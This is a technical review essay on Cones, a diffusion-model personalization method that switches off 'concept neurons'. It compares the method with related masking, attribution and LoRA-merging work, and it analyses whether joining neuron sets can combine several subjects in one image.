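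Even there, the selected weights may not be specific to the subject. Liao and colleagues score each weight by multiplying its size by the size of the text input it receives, and they found that about 53 percent of the selected weights were the same for every prompt they tried. They remove these shared weights, but a random set will include some of them, and retraining those could damage the model more generally.

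Weight size matters for Cones too, because its score favours large weights and zeroing a large weight changes the network more than zeroing a small one. A fair control would therefore switch off an equal number of other weights, each in the same layer as a selected weight and about the same size. It would also be useful to test the set for one cat with the prompt for another, to see whether the set produces that particular cat or just changes how the model draws cats.

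The most informative control would repeat the search for the same subject with different photographs, or with the same photographs and a new random seed. Two random sets of 250,000 weights would share only about 3,300. If two searches for one cat found mostly the same weights, with far more overlap than searches for two different cats, the network would have a fairly definite set of weights for that cat. If the two sets shared few weights and both still produced the cat, many different sets would work, and there would be no special reason to call the one Cones finds the cat's neurons. Liu and colleagues report how much the size of the sets varies, but not whether repeated searches for the same subject find the same set.

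## Why can switching weights off add a subject, and does that show where it is stored?

Switching weights off can add a subject to a picture because each output of a key or value matrix is a sum of positive and negative contributions that partly cancel. Removing a negative contribution raises the sum, just as adding a positive one would. Switching weights off is therefore another way to change a model, besides retraining it, and its success is weaker evidence about where the subject is stored than the term "concept neuron" suggests.

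### A mask is a weight update

Let $W$ be a key or value matrix and $M$ its mask of ones and zeros. The masked matrix is

$$M\odot W = W+\Delta W,\qquad \Delta W=-(1-M)\odot W$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Every entry of $\Delta W$ is either zero or minus the original weight. For a word with features $e$, the layer's output changes by $e\,\Delta W$. Custom Diffusion also adds a $\Delta W$ to these matrices, but its training can give each entry any value, whereas Cones can only choose which entries to cancel.

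Suppose that words have three features instead of 768, and that the weights for one output are (0.4, −0.3, 0.2). The identifier V\* has the features (1, 1, 0), so its output is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. Suppose also that this output must be 0.4 to produce the user's cat.

| Word | Features | All weights on | Second weight off | Second and third off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | (1, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
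| Word A | (0, 1, 1) | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Word B | (1, 0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Switching off the second weight gives V\* exactly the required output. It also moves word A from −0.1 to 0.2, because A has the second feature too. Switching off the third weight as well brings A closer to its original value, but B falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Researchers call these unwanted effects on other concepts interference, and a mask can keep them small only if it switches off a carefully chosen combination of weights.

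A real output offers many more choices. It has 768 weights, and there are about $2\times10^{22}$ ways to choose ten of them, roughly the share that Cones switches off. A good choice removes contributions that add up to the right change for V\* and roughly cancel for other words. However, the search checks only some of those other words, because $L_{\text{preserve}}$ covers only plain prompts from the subject's own category. A cat's mask is therefore not penalized for changing how the model draws a boat.

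### Weights that hold a concept back

Cones uses gradients to predict the effect of reducing a weight all the way to zero, but Liu and colleagues didn't measure how accurate that prediction is. *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Nguyen, Phan and Doan, 2024) measured the accuracy of this kind of prediction for ordinary categories such as churches and chain saws. Its method, component attribution for diffusion models (CAD), estimates how much each weight contributes to a concept.

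Let $J$ be any measure of how well the model generates the concept. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the effect of switching off several weights is roughly the sum of their separate effects:

$$J \approx b+\sum_i \alpha_i m_i$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if weight $i$ is on and 0 if it is off, $b$ is a constant, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight's contribution. One could estimate the contributions by switching off random sets of weights over and over and fitting a line to the results. Earlier researchers who did this for image classifiers needed 100,000 trials to examine a single prediction, and a diffusion model takes far longer per trial because it generates each picture in many steps. CAD uses the gradient instead:

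$$\alpha_i \approx w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}$$

This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Removing a weight should weaken the concept if the weight's contribution is positive and strengthen it if the contribution is negative.

To strengthen a concept, Nguyen and colleagues set $J=-L$, where $L$ is the ordinary training error on a few pictures of it. Then

$$w\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w}=-\,w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=-s$$

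and $s$ is the score that Cones uses. A weight with a negative contribution in CAD is exactly one that passes the Cones test for the same loss. The two methods differ in the details. CAD's loss has no $L_{\text{preserve}}$ term, CAD computes the scores once instead of adding them up over 1,000 steps, and it removes a chosen number of weights instead of all those beyond a threshold.

Nguyen and colleagues' claim to be the first to show that negative components exist is fair only for concepts that the model has already learned. Liu and colleagues had already used the same sign to select weights in 2023, and had published pictures of what appeared when they switched those weights off. Nguyen and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues' method, Cones, but they say that it inserts new objects into a model, while their own algorithm, CAD-Amplify, magnifies knowledge that the model already has. The two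 methods have different targets, but both select weights that meet the same condition.

CAD-Amplify works well on most of the objects tested. For each category, five photographs were chosen and the weights with the most negative contributions were removed from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The image classifier ResNet-50 then labeled the pictures that the model generated. The table gives the percentage of pictures labeled correctly.

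| Category | Target, before | Target, after | Other categories, before | Other categories, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 7.2 | 27.6 | 86.1 | 82.4 |
| Chain saw | 69.0 | 98.2 | 79.2 | 76.3 |
| Church | 76.2 | 93.8 | 78.4 | 74.4 |
| Gas pump | 79.0 | 94.6 | 78.1 | 77.3 |
| Tench (a fish) | 80.4 | 93.4 | 77.9 | 77.6 |

The gains are between 13 and 29 percentage points, and the other categories lose at most about 4. One weakness is that the five photographs had to be ones that ResNet-50 already labelled correctly, so the search may have favoured the features this classifier relies on. The effect was also uneven in Stable Diffusion 2.1, where recognition of parachutes rose from 63.2 to 96.4 percent but recognition of cassette players rose only from 15.6 to 18.6 percent.

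To check the linear estimate, Nguyen and colleagues switched off a small random portion of the weights 1,000 times and compared the actual change in $J$ with the sum of the predicted contributions. They report a good correlation, which supports Cones because it suggests that gradients can predict the effect of setting weights to zero. But random sets are probably an easy case, because their positive and negative contributions largely cancel, which keeps the total change small. Cones and CAD-Amplify choose weights with extreme scores that all have the same sign, so errors in the estimate have more chance to build up.

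Another of their experiments suggests that the linear estimate does break down for larger changes. Instead of removing the negative weights, they made them larger, which should suppress the concept. Across ten categories, the classifier recognized the concept in 78.2 percent of the original model's pictures. Multiplying the negative weights by 1.5 left this at 78.3 percent, but multiplying them by 2 cut it to 3.5 percent. If the effect were linear, the smaller change should have had half the effect of the larger one. Part of this mismatch may come from the classifier, which gives each picture a single label, so a church could become slightly less convincing without changing the result. Still, the estimate seems more reliable for the sign of a contribution than for its size.

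Nguyen and colleagues regard the positive components as weights that store knowledge and the negative ones as weights that suppress it. In their terms, the neurons that Cones finds suppress knowledge rather than store it.

### Masks can solve tasks that a network never learned

"Suppression" is also an odd word for what Cones finds. A user's own cat is very unlikely to have been in Stable Diffusion's training data, so no weight can have learned to store that cat or suppress it. The search adds information about the cat from its photographs. Before Cones, experiments with image classifiers had already shown how much information a search over masks can add to a network.

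In *Piggyback*, Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018) froze the weights of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each new task, they learned which weights to switch off and trained a new output layer. Each weight has an adjustable number that starts at 0.01, and the weight is switched off if that number drops below 0.005. The gradient that updates this number is $w\,\partial L/\partial w$, the same quantity that updates the multipliers in Cones. Piggyback has the advantage of applying the zeros at every training step, so training measures the effect of the kind of on/off mask it will produce, whereas Cones rounds its multipliers only at the end.

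The masks did about as well as retraining the whole network. These are the error rates, in percent, for a network called VGG-16:

| New task | New final layer only | Learned mask | Full retraining | Weights switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 20.0 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 4.5% |
| Birds | 36.5 | 21.0 | 21.3 | 14.1% |
| Cars | 54.7 | 11.9 | 12.5 | 17.0% |
| Sketches | 58.5 | 22.7 | 23.5 | 27.2% |
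| Paintings, by artist | 49.5 | 29.9 | 29.8 | 34.1% |

In two deeper networks, full retraining still scored roughly 2 points higher. But masking can give a network a new ability without changing the value of any weight that stays on.

The ability to tell birds apart may already have been latent in the network, which had been trained on a million photographs. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, removed that possibility by starting from random weights and never training them. They gave each weight a score, kept the 30 percent with the highest scores in each layer, and switched off the rest. At each step the score changes by $-w\,\partial L/\partial w$ times a learning rate, so this search also uses the quantity behind Cones and CAD. In a Wide ResNet-50 with random weights, they found 20.6 million weights that classified ImageNet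 photographs with 73.3 percent accuracy when all the others were off. A trained ResNet-34, which has 21.8 million weights, has the same accuracy.

Their explanation is a counting argument. Suppose that a randomly chosen subnetwork has a tiny probability $q$ of working well, and that the full network contains $S$ subnetworks. The probability that none of them works is then roughly

$$(1-q)^S$$

which approaches zero as $S$ grows. $S$ grows extremely fast, because every additional weight doubles the number of possible masks. The argument treats subnetworks as if they were independent, which they are not, but the experiments fit it. Accuracy was highest when Ramanujan and colleagues kept between 30 and 70 percent of the weights, the range with the most possible combinations. Making the network wider also helped when they kept the same number of weights, since the search then had more to choose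 from.

Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Supermasks in Superposition*, extended this from one task to thousands. ("Superposition" here means a weighted blend of masks, not concepts that share units.) They learned a separate mask of one random network for each of 2,500 tasks. Every task was to classify handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed order for each task. After 250 tasks, accuracy was 94.91 percent, even though the network had to select the right mask without a label identifying the scramble.

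These results seriously weaken the argument that a network must have stored a subject if a mask is enough to produce it. If a sufficient mask showed that a network had stored a task, this random network would have stored 2,500 arbitrary scrambles before the researchers made them up. A much more natural explanation is that the masks contain what was learned during the search. The same could be true of the cat, whose mask is easily large enough to hold a description of it.

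The comparison is limited because the masks are very different sizes. Ramanujan and colleagues switched off 70 percent of a network in their ImageNet experiments, while Cones switches off 1.32 percent of one part of a network. Such a small mask leaves most of what the model has learned in place, so the results from random networks show what a search over masks can do in principle, but not how Cones adds a subject such as a cat.

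### Other sets of weights that also suffice

If a subject were stored in one particular set of weights, methods that leave most of that set alone should have trouble producing it. *SaRA* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes close to testing this by retraining only the smallest weights in Stable Diffusion. These weights do so little in the original model that setting all those between −0.001 and 0.001 to zero hardly changed picture quality, and slightly improved it in some versions. Cones would seldom select such weights, because its score is proportional to a weight's size.

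Yet the smallest weights, which had contributed almost nothing before, could hold a new subject about as well as the full network. For a dog, a clock and a backpack, the average similarity to the photographs was 0.854 when only these weights were trained, compared with 0.842 when Hu and colleagues retrained the whole U-Net with DreamBooth. The match with the prompt was also slightly better, at 24.88 against 24.56.

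Hu and colleagues also compared rules for choosing the weights, but only on an art style. They measured the results with FID, a distance between two collections of pictures, where lower is better.

| Weights retrained | FID | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest, full method | 131.56 | 27.34 |
| Smallest, without the method's two training aids | 134.75 | 27.01 |
| Largest | 130.55 | 25.42 |
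| Random | 133.57 | 26.58 |

They conclude that random weights can't learn the style, but their own numbers don't support this well. The random set is 2 points behind the full method and ahead of the smallest weights trained without the training aids. It also beats the 136.31 that LoRA, the popular add-on method, scored on the same style. The choice of weights had more effect on how well the model followed prompts, which was worst when they retrained its largest weights.

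SaRA shows that a new subject can go into many different places in the network, depending on where the researcher allows changes. It gives its weights new values, so it doesn't show that switching off small weights would add a subject, and doing so almost certainly wouldn't.

A subject doesn't have to be stored in the original weights. *Diffu-LoRA* (2026) leaves the noise predictor frozen and stores each subject in a small set of added parameters. *Stencil* (2025), another personalization method, includes encoders in its overview of the field. These are separate networks that supply information about the subject from its photographs while the base model stays unchanged. According to the overview, retraining the U-Net tends to give the best likeness, but the other methods also make the subject appear.

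Cones offers some evidence that its sets of weights are not unique. Liu and colleagues found a set for a cat and a wooden pot in two ways, by combining the sets from two separate searches and by running one search for both subjects. The two sets performed similarly but shared 53.27 percent of their weights. That is far more than the 2 or 3 percent expected by chance, so the positions are not arbitrary, but nearly half of them could be different without any obvious loss.

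### Could the cat be made of features the model already has?

The best defense of Cones drops the claim that the model could already represent this particular cat. Stable Diffusion was trained on huge numbers of cat images, and it can draw ginger fur, white paws and a torn ear. On this view, the subject is a new combination of existing features. The mask links V\* to that combination by switching off the concept neurons, which are the weights that had prevented it.

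Piggyback provides good evidence that existing features matter. Mallya and colleagues learned masks for the same tasks on three versions of a network called ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet, one trained on photographs of places, and one with random weights. For flowers, the error rates were 5.2, 10.9 and 71.2 percent. The number of weights they had to switch off also tended to be larger for tasks that were less like ImageNet, from 4.5 percent for flowers to 34.1 percent for paintings. Cones needs only 1.32 percent, which fits the idea that a particular cat is a small step from what the model can already draw. (The comparison is rough, because both percentages depend on the threshold.)

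The error of 71.2 percent probably makes random weights look worse than they are. On ImageNet itself, Mallya and colleagues got a ResNet-50 with random weights to classify about 28.5 percent of the photographs correctly. Ramanujan and colleagues reached 68.6 percent with the same architecture, using a different search and a different way of drawing the random weights. Good features still help, but a better search can partly make up for the lack of them.

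Work on image generators also supports the reply. Textual Inversion leaves every original weight unchanged, so the model must already be able to generate something close to the subject. To add a particular dog to a newer generator, Zarei and colleagues retrain the blocks that contribute most to generating dogs in general. Their success suggests that a new subject builds on what the model has already learned about its category.

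This reply is probably right about where the cat's features come from, but it implies that they are stored outside the concept neurons. When the cat appears, the concept neurons are set to zero and contribute nothing to the picture. The fur and paws come from the weights that are still on, including the large majority of the U-Net that Cones never searches. The particular combination comes from the mask, which is derived from the photographs.

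The concept neurons are then at most obstacles, and which weights are obstacles depends on the subject. In the small example at the start, the weight of −0.3 was an obstacle only because the chosen output for V\* was 0.4. A different cat might have required an output of −0.3, and then the weight of 0.4 would have been the obstacle.

Researchers could test the reply with the existing method. If Cones assembles subjects from features the model already has, an ordinary tabby cat should need fewer concept neurons than an object unlike anything in the training data, just as Piggyback needed fewer changes for flowers than for paintings. Liu and colleagues don't report which subjects needed more concept neurons.

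## Can several subjects be combined by joining their neuron sets?

Joining the neuron sets of two unlike subjects, such as a cat and a wooden pot, can put both into one picture, but the evidence is a handful of sample images. The published scores for two to four subjects probably come from a longer procedure that includes a second search. In a later test by largely the same group, people recognized only about one of the requested subjects per picture, whether the prompt asked for two, three or four.

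### Two ways to combine subjects

In plain joining, the user switches off every weight that belongs to at least one subject's set. If $M_A$ and $M_B$ are the masks for two subjects, the joined mask is $M_A\odot M_B$, which is 0 wherever either mask is 0. A prompt with both identifiers should then produce both subjects. Liu and colleagues call this property additivity and describe it as an "intrinsic affine semantic structure" in the model's parameters, meaning that adding the weight changes for each subject combines the subjects.

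Cones supports this with pictures of the cat and the pot, and with a side-by-side comparison with Custom Diffusion's method for merging separately trained subjects. The Cones pictures look clearly better, but the paper gives no scores for plain joining and doesn't report how many attempts failed.

In the other procedure, Liu and colleagues add up all the subject losses and rerun the search with this total, allowing it to select only weights already in the joined set. The new search can therefore turn some of these weights back on, but it can't switch off any others. This is meant to remove what they call "subtle conflicts" between the sets. They found that it works slightly better than searching all the attention weights for several subjects from the start, an approach they say often goes wrong as the number of subjects grows.

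The second search needs the photographs of all the subjects together, so it loses much of the convenience of joining. *SeqLoRA* (2026), a method for adding subjects one after another, argues that joint training in general doesn't scale to large collections and creates a privacy problem when the photographs belong to different people. A user with 20 subjects could make 4,845 different groups of four. Each group would need its own search, while plain joining would need only the original 20 searches.

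### Scores for two to four subjects

Liu and colleagues scored groups of subjects the same way as single ones. Custom Diffusion came second on both measures for every group size.

| Subjects | Cones, prompt | Cones, photographs | Custom Diffusion, prompt | Custom Diffusion, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.337 | 0.698 | 0.314 | 0.685 |
| Three | 0.301 | 0.685 | 0.289 | 0.669 |
| Four | 0.285 | 0.653 | 0.269 | 0.632 |

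The Cones paper doesn't state which procedure produced these numbers. They probably come from joining the sets and then running the second search, because the paper credits that search with making four subjects possible and presents plain joining separately, in a comparison labelled "tuning-free". So the table is evidence that Cones can compete with joint retraining, but not that joining the sets is enough by itself.

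The gaps between the methods are somewhat larger than for one subject, where Cones led Custom Diffusion by 0.009 and 0.003. Cones also won all six comparisons with Custom Diffusion in the user study, by between 7 and 28 votes out of 600. Most of these gaps could easily arise by chance if people had no preference, but six wins out of six are harder to explain that way.

The fall in likeness from two subjects to four is hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues compare the whole picture with the photographs of each subject and average the results. Even if the cat is perfect, a picture of it in a pot resembles the cat's photographs less than a picture of the cat alone. If the pot is missing, the picture's greater likeness to the cat can partly offset its lower likeness to the pot. The average therefore doesn't measure how often all the subjects appeared.

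Some failures also come from the unmodified model rather than from joining neuron sets. Liu and colleagues point out that this model already has trouble with several things in one prompt. Their pictures improved when they added Attend-and-Excite, which strengthens the attention to words the model is neglecting.

The Cones paper also tests learning subjects in sequence. The method switches off the neuron set for a dog, then searches for a chair's neurons in the altered model. In the sample pictures, Custom Diffusion and DreamBooth largely lost the dog's appearance after learning the chair, while Cones preserved it much better.

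The way Cones selects weights suggests why. A weight that is already zero scores zero, so the search for the chair's neurons cannot turn it back on, whereas retraining can overwrite any of the dog's changes. The search also runs with the dog's weights off, so it can adapt to their absence. This makes the sequential test easier than joining two sets found separately, because neither set was adapted to the other.

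### How much do two sets overlap?

Liu and colleagues suggest that joining the sets works because concept neurons are "well disentangled". For the cat and the pot, only 2.42 percent of the concept neurons belonged to both sets. This figure comes from one pair of subjects and one value matrix, which appears from its label to belong to a self-attention layer.

Any two small sets have a small overlap. If two random sets each cover a share $p$ of the weights, they have $p^2$ in common and together cover $2p-p^2$, so the shared part of the total is

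$$\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2}=\frac{p}{2-p}$$

Two random sets of the average size, 1.32 percent of the weights, would have an expected overlap of 0.66 percent. The matrix probably has 640 by 640 weights, so each set would contain about 5,400 of them. On these assumptions, the cat and pot sets, which overlap by 2.42 percent, share about 255 weights, compared with about 70 for random sets.

However, the set size in this one matrix may differ from the average, and Liu and colleagues don't report it. If each set covered 4.7 percent of the matrix, chance alone would explain the whole 2.42 percent overlap. Unless the sets are unusually dense in this layer, the overlap is no lower than one would expect from sets chosen independently, so it isn't evidence that the model keeps the cat and the pot separate.

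The 53.27 percent agreement between the joined set and the set from a single search for both subjects is more favourable to Cones, since it is far above chance. This agreement must come mostly from the photographs and prompts. The score favours large weights, but if every search simply picked the largest ones, the cat's set and the pot's set would also overlap heavily, and they hardly overlap. Additivity predicts that a search for both subjects will select many of the weights that the separate searches selected, as happened here.

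Concept neuron sets don't always have low overlap. Liao and colleagues, who retrain about 5 percent of the cross-attention weights for each subject, report that pairs of sets share an average of 0.24 of their combined weights, compared with 0.026 by chance. All seven sets in a group shared 0.02 of their combined weights, while seven random sets would share almost none. Their method selects weights by the size of the weight and of the text input, not by the photographs' effect on the loss, so it is more likely to choose the same weights for different subjects.

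Liao and colleagues penalize changes to the shared weights when training on later subjects. Although the sets share so many weights, removing this penalty caused only modest losses. The score for matching prompts with several subjects fell from 79.22 to 77.02, and the likeness score fell from 67.21 to 66.89. Even with the penalty, their method sometimes gave one subject the features of another, which they fixed by specifying where in the picture each subject should go.

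### Why separate sets can still interfere

Two sets without a single weight in common can still disturb each other. Switching off a set adds a change $\Delta W$ to the original matrix, and for sets that don't overlap, the changes add exactly. (Where they do overlap, the sum would count the shared weights twice.) Let $e_B$ be the embedding, or list of text features, of subject B's identifier. After joining, the layer's output for B is

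$$e_B(W+\Delta W_A+\Delta W_B)=e_B(W+\Delta W_B)+e_B\,\Delta W_A$$

The first term on the right is what B receives when only its own set is off. The second is the interference from A, which is zero only if the contributions that A's set removes cancel out for B or were already zero.

Suppose the weights for one output are (0.5, −0.4, 0.3). Subject A has the features (1, 1, 0), and its set contains the second weight. Subject B has the features (0, 1, 1), and its set contains the third.

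| Subject | All weights on | Only its own set off | Both sets off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |

Joining the sets doesn't harm A because A doesn't have the third feature. But the −0.4 that B needs comes entirely from the second weight, which A's set removes. B therefore loses its whole output even though the two sets don't overlap.

In a real matrix, one subject's set removes about ten weights per output if they are spread evenly. Suppose each removed contribution has the same size $c$, and for the cat all ten pushed the output in the wrong direction. Removing them moves the cat's output by $10c$. For an unrelated pot, the same ten contributions would have mixed signs and typically add up to about $\sqrt{10}\,c$, or $3.2c$. The pot's own set also moves its output by $10c$, so the interference is about a third of the intended effect. With three other subjects,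 the interference grows to about $\sqrt{30}\,c$, or $5.5c$, more than half the intended effect.

This is a rough estimate, but it fits the general pattern of the results: two unlike subjects can survive plain joining, and each further subject makes it harder. It also predicts that similar subjects will cause the most trouble. If A and B are both dogs, their prompts share the word "dog" and their embeddings are alike, so

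$$e_B\,\Delta W_A\approx e_A\,\Delta W_A$$

and the change that was meant to produce dog A pushes dog B in nearly the same direction.

The second search can reduce interference because its loss includes every subject. It would still fail in the small example, since turning the second weight back on fixes B but returns A to 0.1. With hundreds of weights per output, the search has far more combinations to choose from when looking for a compromise.

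Methods that add up retrained weights have the same problem. *Orthogonal Adaptation for Modular Customization of Diffusion Models* (2023) gives the same interference term for two subjects and calls the effect "crosstalk". It is worst for subjects such as human faces, whose learned changes tend to be very similar. These methods cannot remove the interference completely for every possible input, because with enough training data a subject's inputs extend in every direction the layer can represent.

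### The condition for joining to work

Researchers who study task arithmetic, in which people add or subtract the weight changes from separate training runs, have a formal name for the absence of interference. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call it weight disentanglement. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights, $\tau_t$ the change for task $t$, $\alpha_t$ the strength of that change and $D_t$ the inputs that belong to the task. The output of a weight-disentangled model is a sum of separate parts, one for each task, and each part is zero outside its own task's inputs. This is equivalent to requiring that

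$$f\Bigl(x;\theta_0+\sum_s\alpha_s\tau_s\Bigr)=\begin{cases}f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x\in D_t\\[2pt] f(x;\theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to no task}\end{cases}$$

For Cones, each task is a subject, $D_t$ contains the prompts with that subject's identifier, $\tau_t$ sets the selected weights to zero, and every $\alpha_t$ is 1. After the cat's and pot's sets are joined, the condition requires the model to draw the cat exactly as it did with only the cat's weights set to zero, the pot exactly as it did with only the pot's weights set to zero, and everything else as the original model would.

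Even this strict condition doesn't guarantee a picture of the cat in the pot. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues assume that no input belongs to two tasks, but a prompt with both subjects' identifiers does. A joined model could generate each subject perfectly in separate pictures and still mix them up in a shared one.

Their experiments suggest that real models meet the condition only in part. They trained CLIP separately on eight classification tasks and added the eight weight changes together. The smallest model kept on average 76.5 percent of the accuracy it had reached on each task separately, and the largest kept 88.8 percent. Interference was low for small changes and rose when they increased the strength beyond 1. The best strength was usually below 1, but Cones can't reduce the strength because it removes each selected weight completely.

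They also measured interference directly, by counting how often a model with two changes gave a different answer from the model with only the relevant change. A similar test would be easy to build for Cones by generating the pot from the same starting noise, once with only the pot's neuron set off and once with both sets off, and comparing the images. Liu and colleagues report no such test.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, a different team from the one behind Cones, put the condition into a form that shows what has to be separate. They assume that the output changes in proportion to the weights. Task B is then safe from task A if

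$$\tau_A^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)=0\quad\text{for every } x\in D_B$$

When $\tau_A$ switches off a set of weights, the left side is minus the sum of each weight times its slope. B is safe if A's weights have no effect on B or if their effects cancel, whether or not those weights are also in B's set. In the small example, the second weight is outside B's set but produces B's entire output.

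Liu, Yin and colleagues prove that the condition holds if the two tasks depend on entirely different internal features. They add that this is rare in practice because tasks commonly share features. A cat and a dog would both use the model's features for fur, and even a cat and a pot might share features for lighting or rounded shapes.

The formula also suggests a cheap check. The pot's search already computes a score for every weight, including those in the cat's set. To a first approximation, switching off the cat's set changes the pot's loss by minus the sum of those pot scores:

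$$L_{\text{pot}}(\text{cat's set off})-L_{\text{pot}}\approx-\sum_{i\in\text{cat's set}}s_i^{\text{pot}}$$

If the sum were clearly negative, the cat's set would probably harm the pot. Like every use of gradients in Cones, this estimate is limited because gradients approximate the effect of small changes, and setting a weight to zero isn't a small change. But it could be computed before generating any images.

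### Does keeping the changes apart help?

If most of the trouble with combining subjects came from overlap between their weight changes, preventing that overlap should fix it. Researchers have tested this on LoRA add-ons. A LoRA changes the values of weights instead of switching them off as Cones does, so the results apply to Cones only by analogy.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, trained a LoRA for each of 30 subjects and merged all 435 pairs. They compared a plain sum with two other methods. The first randomly dropped half of each LoRA's outputs. The second also dropped half of each, but chose the halves so that every output unit received a contribution from only one LoRA.

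People chose which of two pictures better represented both subjects. They preferred the plain sum to the separated version in 81.3 percent of cases, mostly, it seems, because dropping outputs harmed image quality. In the fairer comparison, between the two methods that dropped outputs, people preferred the separated version only 52.7 percent of the time, so removing all overlap made almost no difference.

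Earlier results had seemed to support keeping subjects separate much more strongly. Orthogonal Adaptation confines each subject's changes to its own randomly chosen directions, which rarely coincide with another subject's. When the subjects were people, a face-recognition program identified the right person in 74.0 percent of cases before merging and 74.5 percent after. Averaging ordinary LoRAs cut the rate from 68.3 to 9.8 percent.

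That success didn't carry over to a newer model. *LILAC* (Lupaşcu, Ripa and colleagues, 2026) repeated Orthogonal Adaptation on Qwen-Image-Edit, and the identification rate fell from 92.9 percent for one person to zero for three. The zero overstates the decline, because the average similarity was 0.29 and a match required 0.32. But the faces had clearly lost much of their identity, and LoRAs trained without the separation did as well or better when merged.

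Lupaşcu and colleagues got better results by not merging the changes. They added one subject at a time to a picture, with only that subject's LoRA active, and identified 86.1 percent of the people in groups. The LoRAs they had trained for Orthogonal Adaptation also did better this way, with an average similarity of 0.50 compared with 0.36 after merging. This is good evidence that merging caused much of the damage.

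They suspect that the merged changes interfere because each one acts on the whole sequence of text and image at once. Stable Diffusion should have a little less interference, since its cross-attention key and value matrices process each word separately. One could even apply the cat's mask only to the cat's words and the pot's mask only to the pot's words, so that $e_B\,\Delta W_A$ never arises, although the text encoder would still mix some information between the words beforehand. Liu and colleagues always apply the joined mask to the whole prompt.

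*Training-Free Multi-Concept LoRA Composition with Prompt-Aware Weighting* (2026) warns that extra active LoRAs can weaken a character's likeness even when that character is alone in the image. The equivalent test for joined neuron sets would be to switch off the sets for four subjects but prompt for only one of them. This would separate any harm caused by the other three masks from the difficulty of arranging four subjects in one picture.

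### The sets grow faster than the number of subjects

Combining more subjects takes more weights per subject. The table compares the sizes Liu and colleagues report with the largest size that joining average-sized sets could produce.

| Subjects | Reported share of weights | Number of average sets × 1.32% | Reported share per subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.32% ± 0.29% | 1.32% | 1.32% |
| Two | 2.43% ± 0.44% | 2.64% | 1.22% |
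| Three | 4.54% ± 0.59% | 3.96% | 1.51% |
| Four | 7.01% ± 0.26% | 5.28% | 1.75% |

The sizes for three and four subjects are hard to reconcile with the described procedure. The second search can select only weights from the joined set, so the result should be no larger than the separate sets added together. Four sets of average size total 5.28 percent, or less if they overlap. The reported 7.01 percent is a third larger, and Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

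The subjects in the larger groups may have had unusually large sets, but all four would have to average 1.75 percent, about one and a half spreads above the mean. Another possible explanation is that Liu and colleagues used a higher learning rate for groups than for single subjects, which moves the multipliers further and could push more weights past a fixed cut-off. Or the search for these groups may have covered all the attention weights after all.

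If the sets simply added up, their combined size would grow in proportion to the number of subjects, or slightly more slowly because of overlap. If the faster growth is real and not a result of the settings, it suggests that the model needs extra changes to keep the subjects from interfering with one another. If the search covered only cross-attention, the mask for four subjects removes about 1.3 million weights, or roughly 54 of the 768 that feed each output.

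### Cones 2 gives up the neuron sets

In the follow-up, *Cones 2*, Zhiheng Liu, Yifei Zhang and colleagues combine several subjects without changing any weights in the noise predictor. To add a particular dog, they retrain a copy of the text encoder on photographs of it, using a second loss to keep the encoder's output for every other word the same. They run 1,000 sentences containing "dog" through the old and new encoders, average the difference between the two outputs at that word, and store the 4.8-kilobyte result. Adding this stored difference to the embedding of "dog" makes the model generate the user's dog instead of a generic one.

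The shift for a dog changes only the embedding of the dog's word. The embedding for a mug in the same prompt passes through the original matrices, so no $\Delta W_A$ disturbs it. The subjects can still mix through the attention maps if their words influence the same area. To prevent this, the user draws a box for each subject, and the program raises the attention to that subject's word inside its own box and lowers it inside the others.

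The user study for *Cones 2* also covered groups of subjects, with a yes-or-no question about each subject in the picture. The average number of subjects that people recognized per picture is the share of "yes" answers to these questions multiplied by the number of subjects.

| Subjects | Cones, prompt | Cones 2, prompt | Cones, subjects | Cones 2, subjects | Recognized per picture, Cones | Recognized per picture, Cones 2 |
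|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 76.85% | 75.05% | 69.60% | 69.05% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Two | 62.55% | 77.87% | 57.50% | 69.75% | 1.15 | 1.40 |
| Three | 64.87% | 79.20% | 37.94% | 64.42% | 1.14 | 1.93 |
| Four | 42.10% | 77.35% | 28.75% | 59.08% | 1.15 | 2.36 |

With Cones, asking for a third and a fourth subject didn't increase the number that people recognized. At most 28.75 percent of the four-subject pictures can have contained all four, and the true share was probably far lower. Cones can combine four subjects ("four or more", according to the abstract of the published version), but a user may have to generate many pictures to get one that contains them all. Custom Diffusion did slightly worse, with 25.44 percent at four subjects, so the problem isn't limited to neuron sets.

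The CLIP scores from the same test barely reflect this. When the number of subjects rose from two to four, Cones' likeness score fell only from 0.685 to 0.638, while the share of subjects that people recognized fell by half. Many subjects may therefore be missing from the images in the original *Cones* paper too, despite its higher scores.

Part of Cones 2's advantage comes from the boxes, which give it information that Cones didn't have. To check this, the researchers added the same guidance to Cones and generated pictures of two particular dogs in a garden. The pictures improved, but the dogs still took on each other's features, as expected from their similar embeddings. Cones 2's shifted embeddings, used with the same boxes, kept the dogs distinct. These are only sample pictures, but they suggest that specifying where each subject goes doesn't fully compensate for changes to shared weights.

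None of this tests plain joining. The researchers trained Cones for 1,200 steps times the number of subjects, and they describe it as a joint training method that has to start again for every new combination. They count this retraining as one of its main drawbacks. It would be unnecessary if the sets for separate subjects could simply be joined, as the first paper claimed. The researchers don't say whether they tried plain joining and found it unreliable.

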